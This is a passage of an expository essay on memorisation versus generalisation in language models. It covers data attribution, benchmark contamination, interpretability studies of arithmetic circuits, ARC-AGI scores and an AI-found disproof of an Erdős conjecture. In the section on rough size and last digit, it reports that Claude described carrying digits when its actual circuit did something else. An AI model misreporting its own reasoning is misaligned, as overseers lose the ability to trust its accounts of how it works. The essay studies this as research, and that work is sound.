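Like n-gram counts, exact matching misses text that a model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, and in passages of more than 15 tokens, the remaining fragments were so common that the true source no longer ranked first. For the same reason, the low rate of matches that *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found in OLMo's answers to moral questions is weak evidence against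 copying. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the intermediate reasoning and about 1% in the decision, but a decision takes few words, so its share would be small even if the model had copied it.

### Counting related phrases

A training document can contain both a question's subject and its answer without containing any long phrase from either. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, therefore counted pairs of related phrases, one from the question and one from the answer. They estimated the probability of an answer phrase as

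P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents with both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase

They compared these estimates with the probabilities that Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters gave to the same phrases. The rank correlation was above 0.35 for TriviaQA. It was weaker for MMLU, at just over 0.25 on the subjects that mostly require knowledge. It was not statistically significant for translation or for the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. As models got larger, the correlation rose for TriviaQA and fell for MMLU.

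These results fit a division between recalling facts and doing something less tied to particular phrases. But in models above 410 million parameters, scores on all four tasks rose with the number of related pairs in the training text. Relevant data helped even in translation, where the models' probabilities for individual phrases did not follow the counts. The GSM8K result means little, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of those problems.

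### Influence functions

A document can also affect an answer with which it shares no phrases. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without the document, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model alone:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L(z, θ) is the model's loss on document z, and f is the log-probability of the answer. The term −∇L is the direction in which training on the document would move the parameters. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, so multiplying by H⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which moving the parameters would quickly raise that loss. The product with ∇f gives the effect on the answer's log-probability. Without H⁻¹, the formula would be a product of two gradients, much like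 the tangent kernel.

The model f(x) = wx illustrates this. Suppose it has been trained on 50 copies of x = 1 with the answer 2 and 50 copies of x = 2 with the answer 4, so w is 2. We then add the example x = 3 with the answer 9, for which the model predicts 6. If the loss is half the squared error, −∇L is (9 − 6) × 3 = 9 and H is 2.5. Adding one example to the 100 should therefore raise w by about 9/2.5/100, or 0.036. Retraining with the extra example raises it by 0.035.

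Each original example has zero influence because the model already fits it perfectly. This score is correct, since the other 99 examples would give the same w, yet the model learned w entirely from those 100 examples. An influence score measures what one document adds to all the others, so a document that repeats common information can score close to zero. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found, in a benchmark of invented facts, that redundancy makes it harder to trace facts to their sources.

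### How far to trust the estimates

For a model with 52 billion parameters, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC, an approximation that treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of H from much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it needs 3 million numbers instead of 10¹². They also held the attention heads fixed. Computing a gradient for every training document takes about as much computation as pretraining, so they searched only part of the data.

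The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers normally stop before that. Grosse and colleagues instead estimate how a document would change a model that has to stay close to its present parameters and predictions. They expect this estimate to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of new circuits. Induction heads are an example of such a circuit.

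Tests of the method have had mixed results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that it performed poorly in most settings, partly because a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied a related method to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 160 billion tokens of its training text. A plain keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a given fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to state the fact after one more training step on them. Many of the passages found by the influence method only made a common name or a type of answer more likely. A passage that states a fact therefore doesn't always make the model more likely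 to state it, though the two kinds of passage overlapped more as models grew and trained for longer.

Different attribution methods can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

### Influence in larger models

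Grosse and colleagues compared four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One query was a school problem about a girl who sells hair clips to her friends. For the smallest model, an influential document was a legal text about the clips that secure a lift. For the largest, it was a passage that calculates how many friends four girls have on average. Another query was a binary search program with its variables renamed A, B, C and D. Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. An influential document for the smallest model repeated those letters, while one for the largest was a binary search in another programming language with ordinary variable names.

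The researchers picked some of these documents from below the top of the ranking because they were interesting, so the contrast may be less sharp overall. But the same pattern appeared across languages. English documents had almost no influence on the smallest model's answers to the same queries in Korean and Turkish, and their influence grew with model size.

The method detects copying. When Grosse and colleagues had models complete six famous passages, the most influential documents always contained the passage. They found no clear copying of this kind in ordinary answers, where influence was spread over many documents.

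One result does favour a deflationary account. Grosse and colleagues used an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Training sentences strongly influenced the completion "Zorald Pfaff" if they gave the description before the name, but those that gave the name first had little influence, no more than the name alone. One would expect this if the model learns which words follow which, without learning the fact itself. However, influence functions could miss a slower process by which models learn to connect the two orders.

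### Facts and worked procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to compare reasoning with recall. It ranked 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each answer from two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and slopes of lines for both. The models got each type of problem right at least 80% of the time.

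The researchers then looked for the answer among the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%. For reasoning questions, they also counted an answer as found if its steps appeared in separate documents.

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
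| Slope questions with a worked procedure in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The 7.4% is two questions, which would be 5% of 40, so it is presumably a share of a smaller total. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain its lower figure.

For slopes, the influential documents often gave the method, either as a formula or as code that computes

slope = (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

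The same few lines work for finding the slope between any two points. Documents that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others strongly, and most of the other reasoning tasks showed a weaker version of this correlation. Factual questions mostly did not show it, and neither did control questions that looked like the reasoning ones but required no reasoning. Some of the correlation came from the format of the answers. Programming material was also overrepresented near the top of the influence rankings. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common there as in the training data, and other sources of code were twice as common.

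The near absence of answers is weaker evidence than the presence of procedures, because the ranking could include only documents in the sample. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample for answers to the slope and equation questions and found only three intermediate steps, so we would expect the larger model's 0% even if it had stored such answers. They found steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents with little influence. But "7 − 4 = 3" must occur in many documents, so each would add little to the rest, as in the toy model.

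Ruis and colleagues also consider the objection that the models relied on rare documents missing from the sample. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, particularly since the influential documents they found were clearly relevant.

The method itself is also open to question. Removing the most influential documents from fine-tuning data and retraining did lower a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing random ones. But Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, object that studies of pretraining, including this one, had not isolated the property that made a document influential. They trained small models with and without the sentences that expressed a particular fact or grammatical construction, and checked whether influence functions found those sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain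 the fact or construction. A document with code for slopes might likewise rank highly for a reason other than that code, though this would have to be true across many different documents and questions.

### Test problems in other words

Developers try to remove test problems from their training data, mostly by searching for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for what this search misses. They call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, even if the wording differs. For example, one problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that turns a nested list into a flat one. A training document does the same job with different code.

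The researchers searched 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, a newer model in the OLMo family, and all the data used after pretraining. A program that scores texts for similarity picked the closest items to each test problem, and a language model judged which were duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the duplicates.

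The figure for CodeForces is less certain than the one for MBPP. In a comparison with human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, but some errors may remain. With 100 candidates per problem, an error rate of 1.4% after rechecking would be enough that these errors alone could produce a figure of 76%, if they were independent. A more reliable figure is 28%, the share of CodeForces problems for which the single closest item was a duplicate. The search also covered only a small part of the pretraining data, which makes both figures more likely to be too low.

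### Answers, templates or methods

To find out what models gain from such items, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. If the model reuses answers, only the half whose duplicates it trained on should improve. If it learns a template for one kind of question, the held-out half should improve too, and if it learns a more general method, so should the related benchmark. The table gives the changes in percentage points for MBPP, ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MuSR (reasoning problems told as stories).

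| Benchmark and training items | Practised half | Held-out half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact duplicates | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates (best version) | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| MuSR, similar items | – | +2.6 | −3.2 |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |
| MBPP, similar items | – | +2.4 | −2.2 |
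| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Training on exact duplicates of MBPP problems mostly taught the model their answers. On MuSR, the model can't have been reusing particular answers, because its score improved as much on the held-out half as on the half it practised. It seems to have learned a template, which supports an interpolation account of some benchmark scores. Training on a few hundred examples of one kind of problem raised the score on other problems of that kind by up to 22 points, with no sign of a broader improvement. The effect also appeared when semantic duplicates made up a more realistic share of the training data, 500 of 10,000 examples. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on held-out MuSR problems than the same models trained without the duplicates.

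The evidence that the gains don't transfer is weaker. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the benchmark related to MuSR, and the one paired with ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, so neither could easily have shown that the model had learned a better method. MBPP had the most suitable comparison, another set of programming exercises that the model could partly solve. Training on semantic duplicates raised the score on those exercises by almost 12 points, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than a template.

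Merely similar items probably failed to help because the similarity score reflects a text's topic more than the steps needed to solve a problem. For example, a detective story with no puzzle gives no practice at eliminating suspects. The MuSR test was also weak, since even the closest items had a similarity score of only about 0.4 out of 1 and none was a problem of the same type. The similarity that mattered was having the same solution, and recognising that two problems share a solution is already a large part of solving them.

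What a model reuses therefore seems to depend on the task. For trivia and famous passages, it mostly reuses the answer. For benchmarks with many near copies in the training data, part of the score can come from reused templates. For simple mathematics, the documents that Ruis and colleagues found suggest that it reuses methods. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) supports the idea that models can apply methods to new material. It reports that models learned language, code and mathematics better after first training on abstract procedures. That data contained no answers to the later tasks, so the models must have reused something more general.

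## How models carry out arithmetic

The documents that influence a model's arithmetic often contain methods, but they don't show what the model does with those methods, so researchers have looked inside the network. Arithmetic suits this because each problem has one right answer, and because retrieval, heuristics and algorithms should leave different traces there. A heuristic here is a rule that narrows down the answer without determining it, such as "the sum of two even numbers is even".

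| | In the weights | In the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Parts that respond to particular problems, such as 7 × 8 | Scattered, and more common on problems that are rare in the training text |
| Heuristics | Many parts that each respond to a simple pattern and favour all the answers that fit it | Near misses, such as a sum with the right last digit and the wrong tens |
| An algorithm | Parts that compute intermediate results for every input | Slips that become more likely as the number of steps grows |

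One system can fit more than one row. People who do long multiplication still retrieve the single-digit products from memory.

### Multiplication as a graph of steps

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) described long multiplication as a graph of intermediate values. For 7 × 49, the first value is 7 × 9 = 63, which leaves a 3 and a carry of 6. Then 7 × 4 is 28, adding the carry makes 34, and writing 34 before the 3 gives 343. Longer numbers make the graph wider and deeper.

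GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplication problems right, but almost none of the five-digit by five-digit problems, which were the largest. Its accuracy fell more than it would have if GPT-4 had been doing long multiplication with the same small chance of error on each single-digit product. A three-digit problem has nine such products and a five-digit problem has 25, so its accuracy on five-digit problems would have been about 0.59^(25/9), or 23%. However, longer problems also involve more carrying and adding, which this estimate leaves out.

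The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on held-out problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples included every step. Training it far longer, at a cost of $50,000, did not help.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that models match fragments of computations they have seen in training. The whole chain of steps behind a value in a model's working appeared much more often in the training data when the model got the problem right. This is only a correlation, and frequent chains may also be easier, with smaller digits and fewer carries. More strikingly, 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from training, came with at least one error in the written working, so those answers can't have followed from the steps alone.

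*Faith and Fate* suggests that transformers may be inherently limited on such tasks, but later work points to their training instead. *Standard AI models fail simple math without specialized training* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that after standard training, models with up to 12 layers got less than 1% of four-digit by four-digit products right. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) studies a transformer that learned the task through a method that starts with written steps and gradually removes them. The model had learned to connect each digit of the answer to the distant digits it depends on. The paper argues that transformers can do this but that standard training does not encourage it.

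### Current models without a calculator

The best models now do much better than GPT-4 did. In the June 2026 update of *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication right, up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model was marked correct on that last problem in May 2025, but JavaScript had rounded the answer key, so the test may have rejected correct answers. The test has only seven problems, and numbers with such obvious patterns may well appear in training text.

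Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested products in order of size and told GPT-5.2 to reply with only the integer. It got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right. Its first error was on 127 × 82, where it answered 10,314 instead of 10,414. Long multiplication adds 254 and 10,160 here, and forgetting to carry from the tens to the hundreds gives 10,314. A model could store 15,876 products, so the correct answers are not evidence of an algorithm, but the error looks more like a slip in a procedure than a failed retrieval.

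Sato also compared seven Qwen2.5 models on products up to 99 × 99. The share of wrong answers that were off by a multiple of 10, up to 100, rose from 58% in the smallest model to 90% in the largest. The correlation between a product's frequency in web text and the model's success fell from 0.27 to 0.04. Sato takes this as a shift from memorisation to algorithms, but part of the fall is a statistical artefact. The largest model made only 141 errors in 9,801 problems, and with so few errors the correlation can't exceed about 0.2. The correlation still fell as a share of its highest possible value, from about 31% to 18%.

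Language models still make mistakes in addition when the numbers are long enough. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add numbers of up to 100 digits, and accuracy fell with length for every model that didn't run code. Two kinds of error accounted for 63% of GPT-5's mistakes and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model lined up digits in the wrong columns, often because of how tokens group them. In the other, it carried when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when a column added up to 10. For example, it might give 11 + 19 as 20 instead of 30.

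These carrying errors seem to occur independently, as expected of a procedure with occasional slips. They are concentrated in columns that add up to 9 or 10, whereas someone who merely forgot to carry would do so as often at 15 as at 10. This suggests that the model estimates each column's sum, which is a heuristic inside a step-by-step procedure.

### A vote among simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for such heuristics in the neurons of four language models, mainly Llama3-8B. A neuron here is a single number that the network computes within a layer. The number is large when the input fits the neuron's pattern, and a large value raises the scores of certain tokens.

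To find which parts of the model mattered, the researchers ran a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one part's output with its output from a different problem, such as 21 + 17. They counted a part as important if this changed the answer a lot. The model still produced the right answers when they kept only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer and replaced the values of the rest with averages.

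An automatic test matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others responded to even numbers, to numbers in a certain range or to a particular remainder. A small example shows how such rules can give an exact answer to 226 − 68. Suppose three neurons each add one point to every number that fits their rule:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Between 130 and 160 | Ends in 8 | Total |
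|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No rule singles out 158, but their sum does.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that fitted its pattern from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and generally lowered accuracy less on other problems. Removing neurons whose rules fitted a particular problem reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit. So the neurons contribute to the answers in the way their patterns suggest.

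Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so a shortage of rules does not explain its mistakes. Together, however, the neurons on the wrong problems gave the right answer slightly less support. The researchers call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between memorisation and an algorithm. They acknowledge that people chose the categories, so a different set might reveal more order.

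### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic found a more organised version in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, traces how the model adds 36 and 59. The paper describes this process using features, recurring patterns of activity that researchers extract from the network.

When the model adds 36 and 59, two paths run in parallel. In the first, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The rough estimate only has to be within 5 of the correct sum, and the exact path needs only a table of last digits. This takes much less storage than a full table of sums, because there are only 100 pairs of last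 digits, compared with 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100.

The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the publication year, 1995. When Anthropic's researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A stored answer to "36 + 59" would not explain this effect on a citation.

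This reuse has limits. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the attention pathway that moves numbers into place for plain arithmetic was not enough for word problems or code.

When asked how it got 95, Claude said it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found that the circuit does look up the last digit from the 6 and the 9, but it roughly estimates the whole sum instead of carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The training text contains many explanations of carrying, so the model could learn to give this explanation even if it adds numbers differently.

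### Addition as rotation

Small networks trained only on arithmetic can learn a complete algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first the model memorised these and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it got nearly all the other pairs right.

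It does this by turning numbers into angles, as on a clock. On a 12-hour dial, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Adding the angles gives 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network combines the sines and cosines of the two angles with the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its score for each possible answer c is roughly

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

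Every cosine is 1 when c is the right answer. With only k = 1, the next number would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. With these five frequencies and equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found similar circles in three general language models, including two that Nikankin and colleagues had studied. The models represented each number below 100 by a position along a line and on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing a model's internal representation of a number with one fitted to this shape preserved most of the original's effect on the answer. The model also represented the sum in the same form.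 The researchers could not isolate the step that turns two numbers' circles into the sum's, so the model's use of a trigonometric identity there is a hypothesis.

### The same neurons, two descriptions

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons that may perform this step. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, and it uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and plain sums. Removing just 28 neurons from one layer's feed-forward network lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that network lowered it only to 86%.

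Each neuron on its own looks like one of Nikankin's heuristics. One neuron, for example, is active when two even numbers are added. But the neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum's position on a circle with that period. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 6 + 8, where the sum, 14, is at position 0 on the circle of period 2 and position 4 on the circles of periods 5 and 10.

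This description explains why the model tended to answer 14, but sometimes 114, when the researchers copied the relevant internal state from the August question into an unrelated addition problem. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. However, the evidence comes from one model, and the researchers had to amplify the signals to about ten times their natural strength when they moved the sum along the circles directly.

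### Interpolation, algorithm or neither

When a model adds small numbers, its combined heuristics amount to an algorithm with a limited range and imprecise parts. The last digit of a sum and an estimate within 5 are enough to determine it, so if each heuristic were reliable, their combined vote would always give the right answer. The method has no step that repeats for longer numbers, which may be why models make more mistakes as the numbers grow unless they write out their work.

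The rough-size path can fairly be called interpolation, since its estimate changes smoothly with the inputs. The last-digit path counts as interpolation only in a space where 36 + 59 is next to 6 + 9. Constructing that space is most of the computation, as it was for the calculator that placed problems on a line by their sums.

The case for an algorithm is weaker for multiplication and division. Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles explained addition better than a generic statistical summary did, but explained multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5 less well. About 45% of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found important for each operation were specific to it. "Neither" may be the best answer for now. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that a model could also use both kinds of process.

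A mechanism can also look disordered because researchers have described it in the wrong terms. Small transformers trained to multiply and take a remainder seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they turn multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. With remainders after division by 7, for example, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so 2 × 6 equals 3⁵, which leaves 5. When the researchers numbered the inputs by these exponents, they found the same few circles as in addition. The heuristics for ordinary multiplication might likewise be parts of one method, but that is still a conjecture.

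## Performance on problems that had no stored solution

The arithmetic problems in these studies had known answers, which could have been in a model's training data. The hardest test for the deflationary accounts uses problems whose answers cannot have been in that data, because the test writers kept them private or because nobody had found them. By late 2026, models had solved problems of both kinds. They cannot have retrieved whole solutions to these problems, but they may have recombined known methods.

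### Puzzles built to defeat memory

Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is a much simplified example with one-row grids, in which each digit stands for a colour:

| | First grid | Second grid |
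|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 3 0 0 3 0 | 0 3 3 3 3 0 |
| Example 2 | 7 0 0 7 0 0 | 7 7 7 7 0 0 |
| Test | 0 0 5 0 5 0 | ? |

The rule is to fill the gap between two cells of the same colour, so the answer is 0 0 5 5 5 0. Copying either example's answer would put the wrong colour in the wrong cells.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains the puzzles' design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each puzzle is unique, so stored answers don't help, and each comes with too few examples for statistical pattern-matching. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry, and the official test puzzles are private. People find them easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

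Language models failed at the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet, who had designed the test to defeat systems that only interpolate, conceded that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). But OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, so at least the format was familiar.

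ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles whose rules take more steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 for an original puzzle. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%, and the best language model now scores 95.8%.

The foundation suspects that models owe part of their success on both versions to training. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are ARC's colour codes, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. A developer could also use a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the results, and repeat this millions of times. New puzzles would then fall between practised ones, as in Hasson and colleagues' argument about dense sampling. High scores on both versions are therefore compatible with interpolation.

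### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and has a few actions, but gets no rules and no stated goal. In the game cd82, for instance, one action rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player must work out that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people got the same information as the models, and that at least two people beat each game. The private games are deliberately different from the 25 public ones.

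The score for a level is

S = (actions a person needed / actions the model needed)²

with a cap for models that are much faster than people. A model that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level contributes only 1/15 of the score.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two of the leading models of spring 2026. The scoring formula exaggerates how badly the models did. A model that beat the first level of every game, using four times as many actions as a person, would score (1/4)² × 1/15, or 0.42%.

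The analysis of 160 recorded games gives better evidence than the scores. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had noticed by its sixth action that it could rotate the container and dip it, but it never combined the two into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook the same game for a falling-sand simulation. Both models repeatedly treated new games as versions of Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban and wasted actions on that assumption. Opus 4.7 beat one level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then got stuck on the next level, where the real mechanic mattered. A system that retrieves the most similar familiar case would be expected to make mistakes like these. However, the evidence comes largely from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they chose their actions.

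Scores then rose very quickly. The table combines these results with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | – | – | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
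| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored the same on ARC-AGI-1 and similarly on ARC-AGI-2, but very differently on the games. Some of that gap could come from how each was tested, but it still suggests that success on the older puzzles can come from skills that do not carry over to the games, as the foundation suspected.

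### The dispute over scoring

The rise from 7.8% to 99.95% overstates the improvement, because the test setup changed too. The original setup discarded a model's hidden reasoning after every action and kept only its visible reply. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise old material. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score comes from private games, which are harder.

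Chollet replied that programs written specifically for the benchmark are not allowed, but general settings available to every customer are. ARC Prize now reports results both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scores 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still large.

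With OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it did not win by trying everything. It kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists changes to coloured mechanisms. No training text could have contained those notes for a private game. A defender of interpolation could still suppose that the model had been trained on a huge variety of invented games, and the score alone is not enough to tell whether it had. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

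### The unit distance problem

In mathematics, researchers can test models on problems that nobody has solved. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture made by Paul Erdős in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points placed one unit apart in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12.

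Erdős found that a finer grid does better. In a large grid of whole-number points, each point away from the edge has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5. Four are straight along the grid lines and eight are 3 steps one way and 4 the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1, which gives about 6n pairs instead of 2n. By choosing the distance carefully as the grid grows, Erdős reached

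n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, and he conjectured that it must do so for every arrangement. The model proved that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, with a fixed δ above zero.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced them with larger number systems with more symmetries, built a lattice in many dimensions and projected it onto the plane. It used methods that algebraic number theorists already knew well to show that suitable number systems exist.

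The model produced the whole original proof. OpenAI says it is a general-purpose reasoning model with no added proof-search program, and that researchers were testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. When Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether the proof checker Lean had been involved, he answered that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". On OpenAI's account, no outside checker guided the attempt. Mathematicians later checked and improved the proof. Will Sawin simplified one step and showed that δ can be 0.014.

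In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's and explains why people had missed it. To find it, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, persist with other number systems, and know the relevant theory. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Bubeck said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new", and the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said that very similar ideas existed in the literature and that the model had not credited them.

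All this supports recombination, but it is hard to explain as simple retrieval. Erdős repeatedly wrote that the conjecture was true, and most experts agreed. A program that reconstructed the most likely continuation of that literature would have tried to prove it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

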